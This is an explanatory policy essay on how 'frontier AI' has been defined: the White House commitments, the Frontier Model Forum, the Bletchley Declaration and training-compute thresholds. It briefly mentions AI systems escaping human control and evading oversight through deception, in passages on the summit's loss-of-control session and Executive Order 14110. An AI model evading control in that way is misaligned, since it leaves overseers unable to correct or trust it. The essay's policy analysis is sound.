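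The change made sense for these companies because few of them were likely to overtake GPT-4 soon, so the July clause would have required very little of them. The September clause covered a company's next flagship model even if it was far weaker than GPT-4. The new clause was also easier to apply, because a company can compare its own models more reliably than it can rank everyone's.

However, the September clause has little to do with the leading edge of the field. It would cover a small improvement on a weak model and miss a very strong model whose developer already had a stronger one. Because the wording changed from "released" to "produced", a company could keep its best model in the laboratory and release its second-best, and the promises about testing and reporting would not apply to the released model. It is unclear whether the seven original companies also adopted the new wording.

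### A club with an impossible entry rule

On 21 July 2023 the companies also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. On 26 July four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Frontier Model Forum to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge about risks with governments and researchers, and support uses of AI such as the early detection of cancer.

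When they announced the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic (2023) and the other founders defined "frontier models" as large models that can do many kinds of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present" in the best existing ones. Members had to "develop and deploy" such models.

Under a literal reading, no organization could do that. OpenAI's best deployed model on the day of the launch was GPT-4, which was one of the most advanced existing models and could not exceed itself. If OpenAI also had a stronger successor in its laboratory, that model would exceed GPT-4, but OpenAI had not deployed it. Once OpenAI deployed it, the successor would become the most advanced existing model and stop meeting the definition.

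The Forum could have repaired the rule by comparing each model only with other models, or with the models available on the day it came out. GPT-4 would pass both tests. But if Fist was right that GPT-4 led the field, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 would fail both, and Anthropic and Google would not qualify for the body they had just founded.

The founders clearly meant something looser, such as companies at or near the leading edge. A few months later the British government avoided the problem by defining frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The word "exceed" had worked much better in the companies' promises to the White House, which covered models they had yet to release, than it did as a test of which companies could join a group.

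### Twelve months' grace

The Forum later adopted another definition for membership. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can be based on ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities. The Forum still uses "frontier AI" more generally for whichever general-purpose models are state of the art. It made the membership definition broader so that more organizations could contribute.

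The word "other" means that a model no longer has to outperform itself. The 12-month condition means that a model can still qualify after a better one is released, until the better one has been widely deployed for 12 months. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* gives release dates for three models that can serve as an example: OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August 2025), Google's Gemini 3 (18 November 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025). For simplicity, the example assumes that each was better than every older model, that no other model released in the meantime matters, and that wide deployment began on the release date.

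| Date | What changes | Which of the three are frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 comes out | All three |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-5 has been out for a year | All three |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 3 has been out for a year | Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 24 November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 has been out for a year | Claude Opus 4.5 |

GPT-5 keeps its status a year after its release because it still outperforms every other model that is at least a year old. It loses that status once a better model has been out for a year. If the definition had covered only the single best model, GPT-5 would have lost its status on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 was released, so the new rule gives it exactly one more year.

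The result is a "thick" frontier, a band of models instead of a single leader. On these assumptions, a company releasing a model in December 2026 would need to beat only Claude Opus 4.5, not newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But if Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 were equally good, then from 24 November 2026 neither would outperform all other year-old models, and on a literal reading of the rule both would, oddly, drop out of the frontier.

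The Forum also loosened its membership criteria. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company now needs the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a company that mainly distributes other developers' models could qualify. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about their models' weaknesses, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has helped run a safety research fund of about $12 million, backed by its founders and several philanthropists. Its own operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

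### The case for ranking models, and against it

The White House clauses and both of the Forum's definitions are relative, with the comparison made either across the industry or within one company.

The main advantage of a relative definition is that nobody has to show that a model is dangerous. That can be hard even for a developer with a finished model and a large budget, as the long argument over biological weapons tests shows. Showing that a model beats its predecessors on a range of tests is much easier. A relative definition also keeps up with the field automatically, unlike a fixed line such as the open letter's "more powerful than GPT-4". And if the main worry is unknown dangers, the newest and most capable models are a sensible place to look.

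But a model can leave the category without becoming any safer, as GPT-5 did in the example above. An old model's danger sometimes matters less once better models are available and defenders have had time to adapt, but that depends on who can get access to each model. If a company keeps a dangerous model behind strict safeguards and a competitor then publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the second release is probably more dangerous. A rule that covers only models better than all earlier ones would exempt the competitor's model.

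Under the moving interpretation of the July clause, a company's obligations would also depend on when its competitors release their models. Suppose a developer starts training a model that it expects to be the best in the world, and a rival releases a better one a month before the developer's is ready. The developer would no longer have to test its model or report on it, although the model itself hasn't changed.

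Finally, someone has to rank the models, which is difficult because different benchmarks produce different orders, companies know much more about their own models than outsiders do, and the best models may not be public. The Forum lets developers qualify through either ordinary benchmarks or high-risk assessments. That flexibility is harmless when it affects membership of an industry body. It would cause more trouble if the ranking decided who had to obey a rule, because companies would then have a reason to argue that their models ranked lower.

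### Did the companies keep their word?

The most thorough check so far is a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. For the promise to share information, for example, they asked whether a company shared it with other companies, whether it shared it with government, whether it belonged to a suitable forum, and whether that forum shared information about risks. They then searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

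| Signed | Share of the 30 points earned |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37% each |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average score was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged about 40%. The Forum shouldn't be credited with the difference, because its members were mostly the largest developers, which had the most staff and the most reason to publish safety documents. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the promises better.

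Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) earned two points out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because three companies with two points and two with one point make eight points out of a possible 48. Some companies may have stayed silent out of prudence, since describing security in detail helps attackers, but five did publish something.

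Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no models that produced either and got the points automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also promotes the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests for every risk on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements that let a US government institute examine their models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, partly because a promise to "protect children" is too vague for a company to break.

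A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments. The researchers also did not work out which models the commitments covered. They scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, because the September text refers to a company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships. That was reasonable, but on the stricter readings of the July clause, many of those flagships were never covered. The study shows how openly companies followed the spirit of the commitments, but it cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

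Less systematic checks had similar results. On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article reported progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical, but several people told the publication that voluntary promises had been a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

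Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The White House had set up no system to monitor them and did not require companies to report back. In July 2023, Fist had asked for ways for companies to prove they had kept their promises, especially on security. Two years later, Wang and colleagues gave similar advice, recommending precise promises that fit what each company does and published progress reports from each company, perhaps after six months.

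### New promises, with dates

The government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after he left office, but it did not undo the companies' 2023 commitments. Formally, these last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and it is debatable whether a law in one American state would be enough. In July 2026, Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that an outside review had found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

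In September 2026 the White House obtained new promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Donald Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Its four points concentrate on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the original commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia had signed in September 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which also signed in July 2023, did not sign the new one.

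The new promises partly answer the complaint that nobody checked the old ones. In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which lists xAI as SpaceX). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

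Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Frontier Model Forum's four founders, are also reportedly planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) describes it as modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House promises remain voluntary, and the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but not for completing the audits.

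## How did the UK make frontier AI the subject of an international summit?

In April 2023, three months before the White House commitments, the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, a group of experts from government and industry. By early November it had renamed the group, turned it into a permanent institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In those months it also defined frontier AI in two different ways and got 28 countries and the European Union to endorse a third definition.

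### From adopting AI to testing it

The Taskforce began mostly as a way for Britain to benefit from AI. In a press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first trials within six months. They wanted the country to have "sovereign" abilities in a technology they considered strategic. They also promised work on safety, largely because people and businesses would not adopt systems they did not trust.

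The Foundation Model Taskforce's emphasis changed over the summer, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and put safety research first among the group's duties (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Sunak announced the summit in June, while visiting the United States (O'Callaghan, 2023, *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*).

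When Hogarth arrived that month, the science and technology department had one researcher with frontier AI experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth wanted people inside government to test the leading models, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". His advisers included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the spring's open letter, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

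That report, published on 7 September, also announced the group's new name. Hogarth explained that AI approaching human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, that AI better at modelling biology could help people make weapons, and that the name should reflect these "frontier risks".

The government defined frontier AI when it renamed its taskforce. According to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, frontier AI models were "highly capable foundation models, which could have dangerous capabilities" sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security. Anderljung and colleagues had given almost the same definition two months earlier. The British version added global security, which suited a group with intelligence officials on its board. It kept the word "could", so the government had named the taskforce after a category that no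 model was confirmed to belong to.

### A new definition eighteen days later

On 25 September O'Callaghan was still describing frontier AI to newspaper readers as potentially dangerous foundation models. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published the same day, instead defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

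Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* dates the document to 26 September, but the document's web page, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives 25 September. The page also lists every later update: a rescheduled online question session, a summary of consultation events and a list of guests. None of them changed the definition, so it was almost certainly in the document from the start.

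The government had therefore replaced a capability-based definition with a relative one within eighteen days. A model no longer had to be potentially dangerous, only as good as the best models. The introduction gives no reason for the change, apart from a remark that the definition built on ones that "civil society and corporate actors" already used. The closest corporate definition is the Frontier Model Forum's, from July, which has "exceed" where the government's has "match or exceed". British officials may have taken that definition and corrected it, although the similarity doesn't prove that they did.

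Whatever the UK's actual reason for defining frontier AI by comparison with other models, doing so had advantages for a summit host. The government had to decide which companies to invite, and a definition based on danger would not have helped, because no model had been confirmed to meet it. Governments that disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree that some models were more advanced than others. The summit's first objective was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and defining the term as AI that might threaten public safety would have assumed part of the answer.

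The UK government still emphasised danger, which became its reason for holding the summit. On 4 September it announced that the summit would focus on the most powerful systems, particularly their "potentially dangerous capabilities". Officials continued to define frontier AI by its risks as well as its capabilities. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a government press release issued on the day the summit opened, described it as "systems where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks".

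### What "match" and "today's" do

The Forum's use of "exceed" had excluded the best existing model. Adding "match" brings in that model and any rival that equals it, including one from a less careful developer. Under an "exceed" rule, a company could have stayed out of the category by aiming only to equal the best model.

However, it is hard to judge whether one model matches another. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the government's discussion paper for the summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbot Bard as examples of frontier AI. If GPT-4 led the field, as Fist thought, the models behind Claude and Bard did not strictly match it. Officials evidently meant something like "roughly match", but they never said how close a model had to be.

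There was also no agreed way to measure the frontier. The introduction promised work to find out where it was. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote in *Future risks of frontier AI* that there were not yet universally agreed measures of particularly dangerous or helpful characteristics. A model's abilities also keep growing after its main training, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned, and the discussion paper estimated that such improvements cost a small fraction of the original training. A model slightly behind the leaders could catch up once improved in this way, and it is unclear whether the improved or the original version should count.

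The word "today's" is ambiguous in the same way as "current" in the White House commitments. Its meaning was clear at a two-day meeting, but the Bletchley Declaration also uses it, and countries can join the declaration at any time. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the others. Its endorsement could apply to models at least as good as the best of November 2023, or to models at least as good as the best on the day it joined. On the second reading, New Zealand and Britain endorsed the same words about different models.

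The gap between the fixed and moving readings of "frontier AI" widens as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, the successor to Hogarth's team, has been testing frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. The category now includes a great many models under the fixed reading, while under the moving one it no longer includes any of the models that worried the delegates at Bletchley.

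The Government Office for Science read the definition in yet another way. It wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". On the plain wording, the best models of October 2023 already met the definition, because they necessarily matched their own capabilities. The advisers seem to have treated it as an absolute standard of generality that no model had reached. They may have done so because they had been gathering evidence since April, long before the definition existed.

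### Two kinds of risk

The introduction focused the summit mainly on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using new AI abilities to carry out a biological attack or cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions. The government argued that a small set of harms was most likely to come from models at the frontier, and that these two risks needed urgent international discussion.

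The UK government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation outside the summit's focus because it thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. It said it did not want to minimize these problems and acknowledged that frontier models could cause them too. It listed work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7, and said it was addressing such risks at home through its white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to complement this work without duplicating it.

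This division makes some sense. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate without being near the frontier, so a meeting about the leading models is not the obvious place to address that problem. The Council of Europe was also negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But the government did not say in the introduction which of these processes would handle which risks, including job losses from AI. Critics attacked the summit's scope within weeks.

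By late October the agenda was a little wider. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* promised sessions on how frontier AI might disrupt elections, worsen bias or help criminals. The government's summary of the consultation events, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reports that participants had raised many of these subjects, along with lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

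### Why AlphaFold was out and a bioengineering model was in

The discussion paper was published on 25 October according to its web page, or 26 October according to the press release. It came with two companion reports, one from the Government Office for Science and one that drew on intelligence assessments. The government presented the paper as a basis for discussion rather than as policy.

The paper did not cover "powerful narrow AI systems" such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, AlphaFold, or OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. These systems could not perform as wide a variety of tasks as a large language model. The White House had treated image generators differently in July, when it listed DALL-E 2, the predecessor of DALL-E 3, among the models that marked the "industry frontier".

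The summit itself covered more than the paper did. The government's chart of its scope amounts to this:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Frontier AI, such as the leading language models | Foundation models behind the frontier |
| Narrow AI | Systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk systems |

A general-purpose model was in the summit's scope if it was among the best, even if it wasn't dangerous, while a narrow system only had to be dangerous. The government included narrow systems because it could not be sure how general the riskiest AI of the future would be, or whether general models might use narrow ones as tools.

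This excluded general-purpose models that were dangerous but not quite the best. The Government Office for Science expected open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to keep improving behind the frontier and to pose "different regulatory challenges". On the chart, those models were out of scope however capable they became, as long as a better model existed.

### The Declaration, clause by clause

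The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, the 28 countries present and the EU agreed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China both endorsed it, as did Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Their definition of the frontier is a single long sentence, and most of its wording comes from the introduction of 25 September. The differences are in the details:

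- "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The countries made danger a claim about the frontier, not a condition for belonging to it. They also kept the quotation marks that Anthropic had put around the word in March.
- "understood as being those highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models". To say how one understands a term is less binding than to define it. The word "including" leaves room for general-purpose models that developers build in some other way.
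- "that could perform a wide variety of tasks". The introduction had "can". On the new wording, a model might count before anyone had confirmed what it could do, although the change may be no more than loose drafting.
- "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The summit's scope had placed dangerous narrow AI beside the frontier. The countries placed it inside.
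- "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is the introduction's comparison, unchanged, but it now comes after the words about narrow AI.

The order of the definition's last two clauses makes it unclear whether narrow AI also has to match today's most advanced models. The official text puts the words about narrow AI between dashes, so the natural reading is that only general-purpose models have to meet this requirement. On that reading, harmful narrow AI counts as frontier AI however old or modest it is. The requirement could also be read as applying to narrow systems, but it would then exclude very little, because a specialized program for designing proteins already outperforms a chatbot at that task.

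The resulting definition is relative for general-purpose models and capability-based for narrow ones. It probably covers a system that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out, the drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. It also departs from the usual meaning of "frontier", since a narrow system can now qualify because it could cause harm, even if it isn't new. The countries did not say what made a narrow system "relevant", or how much harm it had to be able to cause.

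The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI loosely but described its dangers in strong terms. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the models' most significant capabilities, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. It gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety, above all for systems that were "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". That wording suggests that the signatories did not consider every frontier system harmful.

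### What the signatories undertook

In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries resolved to sustain their cooperation on frontier AI and bring in more countries, so that they could identify and understand the risks "and as appropriate act". They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. Their agenda was to build shared evidence about the risks and develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce potentially harmful capabilities, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

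The countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not promise to pass a law, license a model, stop a training run or test anything. The Declaration has no penalties and no body to decide which models are at the frontier, so countries could disagree about which models its loose definition covered with few practical consequences. The lack of obligations probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same text, but it also makes the definition a poor guide to what either would have accepted in a law.

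The British government described the outcome generously. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of 9 November, ministers wrote that 28 governments had "signed" an agreement that "committed" them to further collaboration, and had reached an "initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI". "Initial" is a fair description, and the countries did agree on the words, but they never tried to agree on a list of models.

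A smaller group made a firmer promise the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China was not on the list. The governments agreed to develop their own testing and safety research, depending on their circumstances. The companies agreed to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

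This plan hardly needed a definition of frontier AI because it applied to named companies and whatever each of them built next, much like the White House's September clause about a company's own most advanced model. Nobody had to work out whether Mistral's next model would match GPT-4. The weakness is that the plan didn't cover a developer that wasn't at the meeting, however good its models. Companies made broader commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

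### What the delegates disputed

About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. The British summaries show where people disagreed, but they attribute views to "participants" or to a session, so they do not identify which country or company argued for what.

Delegates differed over which risks should come first. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes short accounts of the first day's sessions, approved by their chairs. The session on loss of control, led by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no "existential" risk. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, but the evidence was too thin to rule out a future threat to humanity. The session on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, concluded that the known risks of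 frontier AI were already an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights. The summit's scope had given a possible loss of control priority over the harms that the society session thought were already present.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues had thought that no existing model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, but delegates in the summit's session on misuse judged that "GPT4 and equivalents" made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The summary gives no evidence for this modest claim. The delegates also identified the frontier by naming a model instead of applying the definition in the Declaration.

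Participants also disagreed about open-source models. Those in the session on unpredictable advances, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worried that nobody can withdraw a downloadable model after its release. Others valued such models for research, innovation and transparency. Scientists in a discussion led by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, recommended discussing the matter "but not too heatedly", and thought the answer should depend partly on a model's size.

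Some participants wanted to go much further than the Declaration. People in Teo's session raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier AI development. Several people wanted governments to eventually put the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Someone proposed that governments presume models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, either for all current-generation models or for those that reached certain capability thresholds. Setting those thresholds would have required the list of dangerous abilities that Anderljung and colleagues had struggled to write. Delegates also discussed testing models early in training, and whether anyone could develop tools to forecast a model's abilities before training began. They left these ideas for later summits.

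### "Advanced AI" as a rival term

On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7 countries published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations developing "advanced AI systems", a term the texts used instead of "frontier AI". Britain belongs to the G7, so within one week it had endorsed international texts that used two different terms.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament in November, the UK government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into an institute for "advanced AI safety", using the G7's word "advanced" instead of "frontier". Ministers had given the Taskforce its name only about eight weeks earlier. The institute took over the research and testing, while the department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services, which had been central to the Taskforce in April.

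The looser term "advanced AI" suited the institute, which had broader interests than the summit. It planned to test whether AI systems could help with weapons and cyberattacks or showed signs that they could escape control, but also to test for bias, privacy harms and effects on democracy. Like the Declaration, it covered both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with a high potential for harm. Officials sometimes used the two terms interchangeably. They described the international scientific review they had asked Bengio to lead as a report on "frontier AI" in the summit summary and on "advanced AI" in the plan for the institute.

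In the definitions at the end of that plan, the government acknowledged that both terms were "contested". It used them to mean "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". This is close to the dictionary sense of "frontier" and doesn't refer to danger or to a comparison with particular models. The government promised to define its terms more clearly before it responded to the consultation on its white paper.

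## Why was a training-compute number attached to the category?

In the autumn of 2023, a company could not use either of the British government's definitions to tell in advance whether its next model would count as frontier AI, because both required examining a finished model. A rule on development has to apply while the model is still a plan. The plan includes the amount of computation the company intends to use, so some researchers and officials proposed defining the category by that amount.

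### What a rule on unbuilt models needs

In an appendix to their July paper, Anderljung and colleagues listed what lawyers generally want from a legal definition. It should cover all the cases that need regulating and no others. It should be easy to understand and to apply precisely, and it should still work as the technology changes. Because developers also have to apply the definition before training a model, they suggested defining models by inputs such as data, algorithms and compute rather than by their performance after training.

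Compute is the easiest of these inputs to write into a rule because a developer can add it up, while there is no agreed scale for the quality of a dataset or the ingenuity of an algorithm. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* later required those who review the state's definition of a frontier developer to consider similar criteria, namely how simple the definition is, whether companies can tell before training that it applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it applies.

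### The argument for 10^26

Anderljung and colleagues offered a compute threshold as one option among several and made no definite recommendation. Their example was a rule treating any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as one that could show sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

The argument is that models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities, which makes them more likely to have a dangerous one. Most of the evidence in the paper supports the first claim, and even that claim has exceptions. Larger models had done worse on some tasks, although some of those declines later reversed in still larger models.

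Neither step explains why the figure should be 10^26 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25, and the researchers did not argue that anything special happens at 10^26. But the number fits their belief that no existing model was dangerous enough to qualify. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, so the example threshold was nearly five times that amount.

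"Frontier AI Regulation" gave four advantages of a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, developers know in advance whether they will cross it because they plan the compute for large training runs carefully for technical and financial reasons, and it roughly tracks their ability to pay for compliance. The paper used public estimates of computation prices to estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more for compute alone, so a university department would not reach the threshold by accident. The threshold becomes a weaker guide to ability to pay as chips improve, because the same number of operations gets cheaper every year.

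The researchers also suggested using the same figure as a blanket exemption for every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The exemption assumes that smaller models are not dangerous, whereas regulating every model above the figure assumes that large ones might be. Under an exemption, a regulator could still decide that a particular model above the figure was harmless. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, the exemption becomes the more harmful mistake, because it leads them to believe they have nothing to check.

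Anderljung and colleagues anticipated that better algorithms would get more ability out of the same compute, so a model just below a fixed threshold would become more likely to be dangerous over time. They suggested that the threshold could fall according to a formula based on how new models score on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. If, hypothetically, developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same performance, a threshold of 10^26 in 2023 would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026 to catch the same abilities.

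A falling threshold loses some advantages of a fixed one. A company planning a year ahead would have to guess what the threshold will be when training starts. Someone would also have to choose the benchmarks and replace them once models score close to full marks, which would bring back some of the arguments over measurement that the compute figure was meant to avoid.

### Working out the figure for a real model

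Developers and outsiders often estimate training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust every parameter takes about four more.

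Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's technical paper gives about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI reached the same figure from the parameter count and the size of the dataset. The model therefore used a little over a third of the compute in the 10^26 example. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as it used, to cross the threshold with a model of the same size.

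The formula is an approximation that leaves out some smaller computations within each step and any training after the main run. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. These details would not have mattered for Meta, but they might for a model planned at 9 × 10^25 operations.

Outsiders have much more trouble estimating training compute when a developer publishes neither number. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries through mid-2025, and the institute rates only nine of its estimates as high-precision. It estimated compute for several of the others from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

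Anyone who uses these estimates to judge whether a model meets a threshold is partly judging its benchmark scores. The compute figure is objective for the company that trained the model and for a regulator who can demand its records, but everyone else often has to rely on an educated guess.

### Danger in the definition, compute in the trigger

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order's legal term was "dual-use foundation model", not "frontier AI". It defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and usable in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, or be easy to modify to do so.

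The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

These closely resemble three of the four examples in the July paper. The fourth, persuasive disinformation, is missing.

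This definition was based on capabilities, which made it difficult to apply. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for which models had to be reported, and to keep them up to date, so that companies would not have to apply the definition themselves. Until the Secretary set those conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests.

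The definition gave the government's reason for wanting the reports, and the number determined which companies had to send them. A company only had to work out how much compute its next model would use, not whether the model might help someone build a weapon. The drawback was that companies would have had to report a weak model above the threshold but not a dangerous one below it.

Biden also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold fits poorly with a definition that requires broad training data, and it covers the kind of specialized system that Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws. It reflects a weakness of any single threshold, because a model trained only on biological data may need far less compute than a chatbot to become dangerous in that field.

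The interim trigger was barely tested before Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month. Companies may still have had to report training runs they were planning or carrying out while the order was in force. State lawmakers later used the same threshold in their own laws.

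### Better algorithms

Anderljung and colleagues had themselves raised the most serious objection to a fixed threshold, and in December 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, supplied evidence for it. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute.

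A fixed training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some of the best models in the world. McCandlish gave the example of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that fell outside regulation because the rule relied on that figure alone. When Anthropic supported California's law, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

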